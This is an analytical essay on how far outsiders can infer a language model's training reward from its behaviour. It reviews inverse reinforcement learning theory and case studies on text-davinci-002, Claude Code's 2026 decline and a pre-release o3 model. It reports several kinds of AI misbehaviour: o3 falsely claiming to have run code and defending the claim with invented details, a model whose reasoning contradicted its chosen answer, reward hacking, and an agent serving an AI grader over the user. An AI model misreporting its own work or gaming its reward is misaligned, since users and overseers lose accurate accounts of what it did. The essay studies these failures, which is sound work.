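Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) studies how to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Even when the behaviour is known perfectly, many different rewards would make it optimal. A reward of zero for everything is always one of them, because every behaviour then scores the same. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the answer depends partly on the rule for choosing, which a real designer may not have followed.

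Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a large family of changes to a reward that do not alter the best behaviour. Designers often guide an agent towards a distant goal by adding small rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Shaping does not alter the best behaviour when a fixed function, the potential, gives each situation a value, and the bonus for moving from one situation to the next is the new situation's value minus the old one's. If the agent discounts later rewards, the new situation's value takes the same discount. Ng and colleagues proved that adding any other kind of bonus can change the best behaviour in some environment.

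In a language model, a situation is the prompt plus the text so far. Let the potential be 1 if the prompt or the text so far contains "goblin" and the answer is unfinished, and 0 otherwise. If the prompt doesn't contain the word, the model gains 1 point when it first writes "goblin" and loses 1 point when it finishes, so the two cancel. Someone who inspected only the bonuses for individual words would see a reward for writing "goblin", but that reward doesn't change the best way to answer. If the prompt already contains the word, every answer loses 1 point overall. Shaping therefore changes an answer's total reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt, like the last term in the inverted formula.

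Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much different kinds of evidence can reveal about a reward, assuming unlimited data. An agent that always takes a best action reveals very little, because its behaviour fits every reward that makes the same actions best, by any margin. An agent that chooses with some randomness, with the probability of an action rising exponentially with its value at a known rate, reveals much more, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Even then, the evidence cannot distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. The second kind of difference hardly arises in text, because adding a given token to a given text has only one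 outcome. Observed behaviour also leaves open the rewards in situations that the agent can never reach.

An ideally trained language model belongs with the random agents that Skalse and colleagues study. One of those agents is trained with a reward for randomness itself, which is equivalent to using a reference model that treats all actions alike. The analyst knows that reference without measuring anything. For a commercial language model, the reference is a private intermediate version, so an outsider faces the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe and further ambiguity from not knowing the reference.

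### When the training process is also unknown

All of these inferences assume some knowledge of how a reward turns into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. To model people, who pursue their aims imperfectly, they split behaviour into a reward and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into action. If the planner can be anything, every reward is compatible with every behaviour. They prove this by choosing, for any reward, a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour.

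Looking for the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out contrived planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs its planner and reward. By that measure, a planner that ignores its reward, paired with a reward of zero, is among the simplest explanations. Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also produces one that is almost as simple. An agent that tries to maximise R and an agent that tries to minimise −R behave identically, and a program for one needs only a few extra symbols to become a program for the other.

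The argument that sensible explanations of human behaviour are more complicated than silly ones is weaker, because the paper offers it as an informal conjecture and all the paper's claims about simplicity depend on a reasonable choice of programming language. The sign-flipping result needs fewer assumptions and is the one that applies to language models. For a model, the planner is everything the developer does between writing the reward and releasing the weights. An outsider who assumed nothing about that process could not rule out a reward that heavily penalised goblins.

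Few outsiders should be so agnostic, because engineers build training software to make high-scoring answers more likely, and it is reasonable to assume that it mostly works. That assumption excludes the flipped explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires assumptions of this sort, which observation alone cannot supply. For a language model, the assumption is about engineering, so someone with the company's code and logs could confirm it. It can still be wrong in its details. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats a mistaken model of how behaviour relates to reward as a separate problem from ambiguity.

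### A sound reward can still produce an unwanted habit

Even someone who recovered every signal in a model's reward would have to compare the reward with what the designers wanted to establish a misfire. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how delicate that comparison can be, using a cleaning robot that earns one point for each of three rooms it cleans. If the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, a higher score never means a worse result for the owner. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the robot can raise its score by switching from cleaning only that room to cleaning only the other two, which leaves the owner worse off. The robot's reward is the same in both cases. The paper also proves that when an agent can randomise its behaviour without restriction, almost any two rewards that are not equivalent rank some pair of behaviours in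 opposite orders. Finding that a reward could favour bad behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it did.

A model sometimes learns the wrong goal even though its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this failure as competently pursuing an unintended goal despite correct feedback throughout training. It happens when two goals earn the same reward in training but lead to different behavior later.

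The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, as the designers intended. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced this problem. In a maze experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, which left open whether the goal was the colour or the shape. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

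Langosco and colleagues note the parallel with inverse reinforcement learning. An analyst watching the CoinRun agent in its training levels could not tell whether it was pursuing coins or the right-hand wall, and the agent had no better basis in those levels for distinguishing the two goals.

Language models can fail in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions where option A was the correct answer. The reward was accurate for every question, but the model learned to choose by position. When A was wrong, its written reasoning sometimes supported the correct option while it still chose A. Shah and colleagues produced a similar error without using a reward. They prompted the language model Gopher with ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions with two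 unknown variables. In each example, the model asked for the missing values before answering. When Gopher was then given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats a badly specified goal and a badly generalised one as separate routes to unwanted behaviour, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both can occur in the same system. Telling them apart would require checking how the training reward scores the unwanted behaviour. The CoinRun reward gives no points for running past the coin, whereas a reward that misfired would give the unwanted answer a high score. This check is simple but requires access to the reward.

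Even people close to the training may be unable to tell afterwards whether a model misgeneralised or its reward was at fault. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Shah and colleagues thought the model might have seen few harmful requests in training and learned to be informative about everything, which would be misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people comparing answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the reward was at fault. One of the model's creators guessed that the rewards for such answers had been noisy, with some raters favouring them and others not. Shah and colleagues left the case unresolved.

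### What an outsider could still recover

Ambiguity about the reward doesn't matter when every reward that fits the evidence gives the same answer to the question being asked. Skalse and colleagues use this as the test of whether a source of evidence is good enough for a purpose. Some extra knowledge can settle whether the total reward favoured metaphors without settling the harder question of which signal was faulty. The table assumes that the ideal formula holds.

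| What the outsider knows | What follows about the reward | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained model's answer rates | Nothing about its direction | Almost everything |
| Also, limits on the reference model's rates | Sometimes the direction, and a range for the gap | Exact gap, β, separate signals |
| Also, the reference model's exact probabilities | Gaps between answers to the same prompt, in units of β | β, separate signals |
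| Also, β | The same gaps in the reward's own units | Separate signals |
| Also, every signal's contribution but one | The contribution of the remaining signal | Whether the designers wanted it |

Even rough limits on the reference model's behaviour can be useful. If an outsider had good reason to think that the reference model used creature metaphors between 5 and 20 per cent of the time, a current rate of 50 per cent would imply a gap of between 1.4β and 2.9β. The whole range is positive, so the total reward would have favoured answers with metaphors. But such limits are hard to justify, because the reference model has usually been fine-tuned on private data, and rates from somebody else's open model may be a poor guide to it.

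Exact probabilities from the reference model show the relative sizes of the reward's preferences as well as their directions. If creature metaphors come out 2.2β ahead of plain answers and sporting metaphors 1.1β ahead, the reward's preference for creature metaphors was twice as strong as its preference for sporting ones, whatever the value of β. Outsiders can make such comparisons when developers publish the weights of both the reference and trained models. Researchers have tried to recover rewards from open models this way, although *IR$^3$* (2026) and *Learning from Failures* (2025) both acknowledge that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

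An outsider without the reference model can compare two trained models instead. If both started from the same reference model with the same β, and their total rewards differed in only one signal, dividing one model's probabilities by the other's cancels out the reference. If the rate of metaphors then rose from 10 per cent in one model to 50 per cent in the other, the changed signal would have added 2.2β to the metaphor's advantage. Successive commercial releases rarely meet those conditions.

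Varying the training conditions while holding the reward fixed can also help identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that choose with some randomness and showed that observing their behaviour under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. With language models, the equivalent would be to train two models from the same reference model on the same reward, using two known values of β. If metaphors made up 50 per cent of answers with β at 1 and 25 per cent with β at 2, the formula would give a reward gap of 2.2 and a metaphor rate of 10 per cent in the reference model, even if nobody had seen that model. Only the developer, not a customer, could run this experiment.

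Token probabilities make whichever of these comparisons is available more precise, because they replace most of the counting of sampled answers. If the model reasons before it answers, those probabilities apply only after one particular stretch of reasoning, so a tester would have to average over many. Token probabilities from the trained model alone also don't solve the reference problem, because even an exact value for the 50 per cent would not help the tester choose between the three rows of the earlier table.

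### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible model, which nobody computes for real language tasks. Developers approximate it with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the weights in small steps using sampled answers. Training may stop before reaching that model or end at a different one.

Even an outsider with every number the formula needs could be misled by one common departure from the ideal model. Suppose a program gives 1 point to any correct answer and 0 to any wrong one, and both the plain answer and the metaphor are correct. Their rewards are equal, so the ideal model would keep the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, real models tend to concentrate their probability on a few correct answers, because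 that is easier to learn than the full spread. If training happened to concentrate probability on the metaphor, the inverted formula would wrongly indicate that the reward strongly favored metaphors.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to the aim of maximising average reward, and finds that the drift penalty only restrains that pressure. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that, in planning problems, the variety of answers keeps falling without the penalty. Both findings make it risky to infer a large reward from a dominant habit.

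Some algorithms optimise a different target. In Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With two answers in a group, rewards of 0.80 and 0.81 become −1 and +1, and so do rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. Training therefore never uses the size of the gap, which the inverted formula is supposed to recover.

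Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out which answer probabilities the algorithm converges to, ignoring its limit on the size of each step. GRPO raises the probability of better-scoring answers, but by a different rule from the exponential one. If there are two possible answers, groups of two, and a reward that always ranks the same answer higher, their analysis implies that this answer ends up with a probability of at least 1 − β, where β is the weight of the drift penalty. At 0.04, the default in a widely used Hugging Face training library, that is at least 96 per cent, however small the difference in reward. Changing the drift penalty to the ordinary KL divergence and dropping the division by the standard deviation would restore the exponential formula. An outsider therefore needs to know which variant a company used to know which formula to invert.

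The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it cannot account for the transfer that OpenAI inferred when mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Anyone who inverted the formula on prompts without that personality would infer a reward for goblins in conversations where the Nerdy reward had never applied.

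## Other causes that look the same from outside

Anyone who suspects that a reward caused an odd habit has to ask how well the other possible causes would explain it.

### How the rival causes work

The earliest possible cause is the text that trained the base model. Training on that text makes a continuation likely if people often wrote it after similar words, whether or not anyone would approve of it as an answer. For example, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) reports that davinci, an early OpenAI base model, slightly preferred 42 when asked for a random number between 0 and 100. This is probably because people online love 42, a famous joke from Douglas Adams's novels.

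Supervised fine-tuning works the same way on a much smaller and more uniform set of text. Training raises the probability of every token in the example answers, including tokens nobody thought about. If three examples in ten open with the same hedge, the model will tend to open with it about that often on similar prompts, and may also use it on prompts unlike any in the set. Fine-tuning data is contaminated when the example answers contain a habit the developer did not mean to teach.

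A habit that passes from one model to another through example answers may be visible in the data, as the creature words were in GPT-5.5's, or it may not. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model, the teacher, a system prompt about loving owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded everything except plain numbers in a fixed format, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on what remained. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. In another experiment, a student learned to give harmful answers from a harmful teacher's numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

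The trait usually failed to pass when teacher and student came from different base models. To explain this, Cloud and colleagues prove that if the two models started from the same weights, a single small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any data will not move it away from the teacher in other respects, and will generally move it closer. One company's successive models may well share a base model. OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data, but this may not have removed every trace of the preference behind them. Nobody has shown that goblins spread this way, but searching the data and finding no creature words would not rule it out.

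In a product, a system prompt that demands short answers can make a model seem careless, and a lower effort setting can make it seem less intelligent. The product's software also controls how much of the earlier conversation the model receives on each turn, and if something is left out, the model may repeat work or contradict itself. A user could easily mistake this for a change of character.

Two more causes involve the training process but no faulty reward. A model can generalise badly from a sound reward, like the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin. The developer's choice between finished models can also introduce the behaviour. Suppose a company trains five versions of a model and releases the one that users like best in a trial. If one version happens to flatter more than the others, users may prefer it for that reason, and the company would release it even though no reward signal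 favoured flattery during training.

### How little a symptom tells

Bayes' rule measures how far an observation should shift belief between two causes. For a reward misfire and contaminated fine-tuning data, it gives

new odds = old odds × P(symptom | misfire) / P(symptom | contaminated data)

Suppose a model overuses a metaphor, and an outsider judges that this would happen with probability 0.9 if a reward had misfired and 0.8 if the fine-tuning data were contaminated. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, so the odds of a misfire relative to contamination rise by a factor of only 1.125. If the two causes were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a misfire rises from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. The overused metaphor can feel like confirmation of a misfire because a misfire would probably produce it, but contamination would be almost as likely to do so.

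The probability of a misfire is even lower when there are more possible causes. If a misfire is one of five equally likely causes, and each of the other four would produce the symptom with probability 0.8, observing the symptom raises the probability of a misfire from 20 per cent to 22 per cent.

More examples help only if they add new evidence. A hundred screenshots of the same metaphor are much closer to one symptom than to a hundred. Moving from even odds to ten to one would take 20 symptoms, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 and independent of the others given the cause.

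An observation is useful when one cause makes it likely and the other does not. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Observation | Probability if a reward misfired | Probability if the fine-tuning data were contaminated | Odds multiply by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model overuses the metaphor | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 |
| The habit became worse in the latest release | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
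| The metaphor is almost absent from the fine-tuning data | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 |

Users can make the first two observations, but only the developer can make the third, which would nearly settle which of these two causes is responsible.

An outsider has to guess how likely a habit would be if the reward had misfired, and how likely it would be if the reward had not. The usual mistake is to estimate only the first probability, which is easy to set high because it is easy to imagine a reward that would produce the habit.

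### text-davinci-002 and the wrong training method

In 2022, many people who studied language models wrongly believed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, a model it offered through its API, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model based on people's preferences. *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally had "due to RLHF" in its title.

When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied, in nearly the same words, that there was no one answer. It often gave a single token more than 99 per cent probability where davinci would have spread the probability over several. Asked for a random number from 0 to 100, it strongly preferred 97, and it described a supposedly fair die that kept landing on its highest number. When the prompt asked it to imitate a Python interpreter, however, it produced a fairly even spread of numbers.

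Janus used the name "mode collapse" for this narrowing of a model's answers. Raising the temperature did not undo it. At 1.4 the answers about bugs barely changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense without first becoming more varied. Janus also rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue. The new text would fit the change for a sentence or two, then often return to the same conclusion, sometimes word for word.

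Janus first thought the model had overfitted to a pattern in its fine-tuning data, probably tactful answers to controversial questions. Janus changed this view because of a story told by a lawyer for Google's chatbot LaMDA, in which the narrator kept walking out almost as soon as the plot had begun. The fine-tuning data were unlikely to contain many such stories, so janus looked for something that affected the model more generally. Reinforcement learning fitted well because it was already known to make a model's outputs less varied.

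Then several sources told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), janus could not recall exactly how they had gone from assuming RLHF to being certain of it, and suspected they had taken silence from people who seemed likely to know as confirmation. Janus had discussed the model's behaviour as "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and none had objected. Yet OpenAI had already published a side note stating that the InstructGPT models in its API used a "similar but slightly different" training method.

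OpenAI soon disclosed the method. According to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that summarises OpenAI's model index, the company had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on answers written by people and on model answers that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI called this method FeedME. It had used RLHF to train the successor, text-davinci-003, not text-davinci-002.

A model trained to imitate only top-rated answers is about as likely to become repetitive as one trained with RLHF, because it learns from a narrow selection. Janus had good reason to expect repetitive answers from reinforcement learning, but not to expect that this method would avoid them. The early hunch about fine-tuning data was closer to the truth than the theory that replaced it.

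The correction does not completely rule out reinforcement learning as a cause. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told another commenter that the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, they could have acquired the habit that way and passed it on, but OpenAI did not say how it had trained them. The labellers' ratings also worked much like a reward signal, because they determined which answers the model would imitate. People's preference for noncommittal answers could therefore have produced the stock reply under either method.

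Once OpenAI had disclosed the training methods, outsiders could compare the models. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the strong preference for 97 was missing from text-davinci-003, the model that was trained with RLHF. Across four random-number prompts, the answers of the base model, davinci, were not consistently more varied than those of the two trained models. The story about the lawyer also looked like weaker evidence, because at a low temperature of 0.3, davinci had the narrator or another character leave in six of its first ten continuations. The abrupt exit may have had more to do with the prompt than with any later training.

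Commenters raised good objections to this comparison. One pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were both built on code-davinci-002, and the post then made that model its main comparison. Another had found text-davinci-003 much harder to steer than text-davinci-002 when writing poetry, and argued that the post was wrong to measure the spread of next-token probabilities, because a model's word choices can vary at every step while every story still ends at a wedding. The post also notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published after the experiments, found that RLHF made the model's probabilities less reliable.

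RLHF may well narrow a model's answers, even though it doesn't explain text-davinci-002's narrow answers. The comparison required a base model, two models derived from it, token probabilities and a public description of the training, and its result was still open to dispute. OpenAI later withdrew access to code-davinci-002.

### The Claude Code decline of spring 2026

Four years later, users of Claude Code had far more data but still could not identify the cause of a change. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which reads and edits a customer's files and runs commands. In March and April 2026, many heavy users complained that it had become hasty, forgetful and prone to giving up. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports speculation that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model to save money or to free computing power for its next model, Mythos. It also mentions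 the theory that nothing had declined and users had grown accustomed to something that once amazed them.

The best-known complaint appeared on GitHub in early April. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) also names Laurenzo as the person who filed it, and credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. A full version of the analysis, which benvanik (2026) posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. Vanik had Claude write it from the logs.

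The logs record what the agent did, so the analysis did not have to rely on impressions. It found that Claude had been reading much less code before changing it:

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files it had not recently read | Estimated reasoning per block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | About 2,200 characters (to 8 February) |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | About 720 in late February, 560 in early March |
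| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | About 600 (from 12 March) |

Anthropic began hiding Claude's reasoning during March, so for the last column, the analysis estimated the length of hidden reasoning from the length of the signature that came with each block. Where both the reasoning and the signature were visible, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971.

Its summary then attributes the decline to the hiding of the reasoning, which began on 5 March and was complete by 12 March. But its own estimates show that the large drop came in February, and that the reasoning was about 560 characters long just before the hiding began and 600 afterwards. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that the setting changed only what users saw and did not affect how much the model reasoned, which is consistent with the signature data.

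Other parts of the analysis are weaker than they look. A script that detected Claude trying to stop early or disown a problem was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to such incidents, and if it was not yet running in February, the absence of earlier detections is not evidence of a change. The total is also uncertain, because the listed categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176. Vanik's work changed too, from one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more across ten projects in March. The number of files read per edit had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first two weeks of the logs, within the period treated as good. The first week had only a few days of data, but the fall was proportionally as large as the one that caused the alarm.

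On 23 April, after weeks of complaints, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* named three changes, all in the product layer:

| Start | Change | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 March | Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | 10 April |
| 16 April | A system prompt instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words | 20 April |

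The users were right that the product had become worse and that the cause involved reasoning. Anthropic had lowered Claude's default reasoning effort and then accidentally introduced a bug that discarded some of its reasoning. Some individual reports fit these changes quite well. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a Microsoft research manager who had set the effort to maximum and still found Claude sloppy and likely to repeat mistakes. The lower default could not have affected those sessions, but the bug could have.

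Suspicions of deliberate sabotage had less support. Anthropic intentionally lowered the effort setting and announced the change in a message inside the product, but said it did so because of long delays. It denies ever intentionally degrading its models. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many customers still blamed a shortage of computing power. A company short of computing power would also have had good reason to lower the setting, so users' logs cannot establish the motive.

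Some measurements that circulated during the dispute showed no decline. Nolan cites tests by the security firm Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of coding tasks, compared with 51 and 50 per cent for two older Claude models.

Anthropic's list also doesn't explain why the decline began. The number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 to 2.8 between the week of 9 February and the week after, but the first change on the list, to the effort setting, came on 4 March. Vanik's logs end on 1 April, so the second change could have affected only their last week, and the third cannot have affected them.

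bcherny had offered an earlier candidate. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code began to use adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason. After a customer supplied five bad sessions, bcherny wrote that all of them had used high effort, and that the turns in which Claude invented facts contained no reasoning at all. This pointed to adaptive thinking giving some turns too little. Anthropic's later list does not include it. Nor does the list address a complaint that InfoQ (2026) found on Reddit, that Claude Code was handing more tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model.

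If adaptive thinking was responsible, the cause may still lie partly in training, because a model must learn somewhere how long to reason. A reward that penalised long reasoning too heavily could produce such skipped turns, as could fine-tuning examples with too little reasoning. One participant in the discussion of bcherny's reply blamed RLHF for Claude's eagerness to finish and move on. No public evidence confirms this or rules it out. Another participant, who had used Claude since December through different software that had hardly changed, reported the same decline. Anthropic maintains that its API was unaffected.

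Anthropic had trouble finding the causes. Its staff and tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments helped conceal the bug, which took more than a week to track down. The 25-word instruction had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic identified its effect only by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. Customers couldn't remove lines from Anthropic's prompt.

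### Invented code runs and confident guesses

Some behaviour looks so much like the result of a bad reward that it is easy to overlook other causes. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, on a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to launch. The tested version had no tool for running code, yet it often told users it had run code. In one conversation it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. When testers challenged such claims, it tended to defend them by inventing more details, such as having made a mistake when copying out the result.

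Transluce offered several explanations for o3's tendency to invent things and did not choose between them. A reward for correct final answers might have taught o3 to guess when it could not solve a problem, because admitting failure earned no reward. OpenAI might have trained the model with a code tool and so taught it to talk as if it always had one. The model might have learned to agree with users who assumed that it could run code. The tendency might also have come from the base model.

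One of Transluce's explanations was that the software removed o3's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, the model no longer had any record of it. Anthropic's later bug removed earlier reasoning in a similar way, which caused forgetfulness and odd choices. Missing reasoning can therefore be part of why a model gives a false account of its own work, but it doesn't explain why o3 made something up instead of admitting that it didn't know.

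OpenAI says it trains its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on their chains of thought. Rewards could therefore explain the models' behaviour, and considering them doesn't repeat the mistake people made about text-davinci-002. But OpenAI's statement doesn't show what the rewards were, or whether they ever favoured a false claim about running code.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), OpenAI researchers Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most tests encourage guessing because they give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, which is never worse than the zero for "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses c points, the average becomes p − c(1 − p), and guessing scores better than "I don't know" only when p is greater than c/(1 + c).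 With a one-point penalty, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with a three-point penalty, only when it is more than 75 per cent sure.

Kalai and colleagues' argument is mainly about the tests developers use to compare models. If a company releases whichever candidate has the best accuracy, those tests could encourage guessing without contributing to any training reward. They also argue that base models will make some errors whatever happens later, because arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be inferred from patterns in the text.

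Models now differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports what the firm calls the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026 it was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap could mean that Google penalised wrong answers in training and OpenAI did not, but it could also have other causes.

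The same reward can lead to very different error rates, so error rates alone do not show that a reward design misfired. Suppose two models are trained with a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy, and it answers only when it is more than 50 per cent confident. Each is given 100 questions and declines 40 because it has only a 10 per cent chance of getting each of them right. On the other 60, the first model is 99 per cent confident in each answer and gets about 0.6 wrong on average, while the second is 60 per cent confident and gets about 24 wrong.

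The first model's hallucination rate is 0.6 out of 40.6, or about 1.5 per cent, and the second's is 24 out of 64, or 37.5 per cent. The models differ only in knowledge. Poor calibration may also lead a model to answer when it should decline, which would raise the rate even with the same reward.

Developers can also change the rate by fine-tuning a model on examples of admitting ignorance, without penalizing wrong answers at any stage. The effort setting may also affect the rate, and Artificial Analysis tested Astra at maximum effort and Argon at high. Even if the two rewards did differ, the reference model would still be unknown, and one company may have started reinforcement learning with a model that already declined more often.

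Google's own models show how fast the rate can change. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put Gemini 3 Pro at 88 per cent in November 2025. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so that figure is not directly comparable with the later 4 per cent. The removal probably explains little of the drop, though, because easy questions produce few wrong answers. Google almost certainly changed something, but a new reward, new examples or a different base model could each have had this effect.

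The designers may not even consider a high hallucination rate a fault. The scores that Artificial Analysis publishes imply that Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, gets about 68 questions in 100 right and 22 wrong, a hallucination rate of nearly 70 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, Carbon scores 54 and Fable 46. If a wrong answer loses only half a point, Fable scores 57 and Carbon 56. A company that wanted its model to offer a best guess could choose the second scale and be content with the result.

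Outsiders still infer rewards from behaviour, sometimes reasonably. In November 2026, thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, even where the user wanted something else. A reward based on an AI grader would explain that well, but so would fine-tuning on answers that an AI grader had selected, much as human labellers selected the answers for text-davinci-002.

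## What comparative prompt experiments can show

In a comparative prompt experiment, an outsider sends a model matched prompts that differ in one feature and compares the answers statistically. This provides better evidence than a striking conversation. A good experiment can establish that a habit is real and that some feature of the prompt triggers it, but it cannot identify the training step behind the habit because all the answers come from a finished model.

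### Designing the experiment

Suppose an outsider in early March 2026 had wanted to test whether the Nerdy personality made GPT-5.4 mention goblins. Before collecting any answers, the outsider would have to write a hypothesis that specifies the model, the feature and the outcome. One such hypothesis is that GPT-5.4 uses "goblin" or "gremlin" in a larger share of its answers to everyday questions when the system prompt asks for the Nerdy personality. Because the goblins turned up in metaphors, the questions should be ordinary requests that don't mention creatures or fantasy, such as explaining a tax form or fixing a script.

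A tester asks the model each question under two system prompts that differ only in the feature being tested. Comparing the Nerdy prompt with no system prompt would vary several things at once, including the length of the instructions and the request for playfulness. A second prompt of similar length that asks for playfulness without nerdiness would show whether playfulness alone is enough to produce the behavior. OpenAI published the Nerdy prompt with gaps, so testers could either use the incomplete text or select Nerdy in ChatGPT while it was still available. Using ChatGPT meant testing the prompt together with the rest of the product layer.

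The tester then keeps the model version, effort setting and maximum answer length the same, and sends the requests from both groups in random order. If all the Nerdy requests went out on Monday and all the others on Tuesday, anything the company changed overnight would look like an effect of the personality. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) held back each question until every session was ready, then submitted it to all of them within seconds.

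A program can count mentions of goblins, but measuring flattery requires a judge, either a person or another model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a comparison if they are the same for both groups, unless the groups differ only in something the judge cannot detect. The judge should not know which group an answer came from, because a judge who knows may well treat the groups differently.

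Researchers also need to choose their analysis in advance. If nothing differs and the tests are independent, testing 20 creature words separately at the 5 per cent level gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here makes it 0.25 per cent. Wang and colleagues made 63 comparisons and used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the differences declared significant.

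Testers can explore first if they then confirm what they find with new material. Kaplan tried questions on seven kinds of behaviour, found the clearest shifts in two, and wrote new questions on those two for the reported results. The score across all seven had not moved, so a tester who looked only at that score would have missed the shifts.

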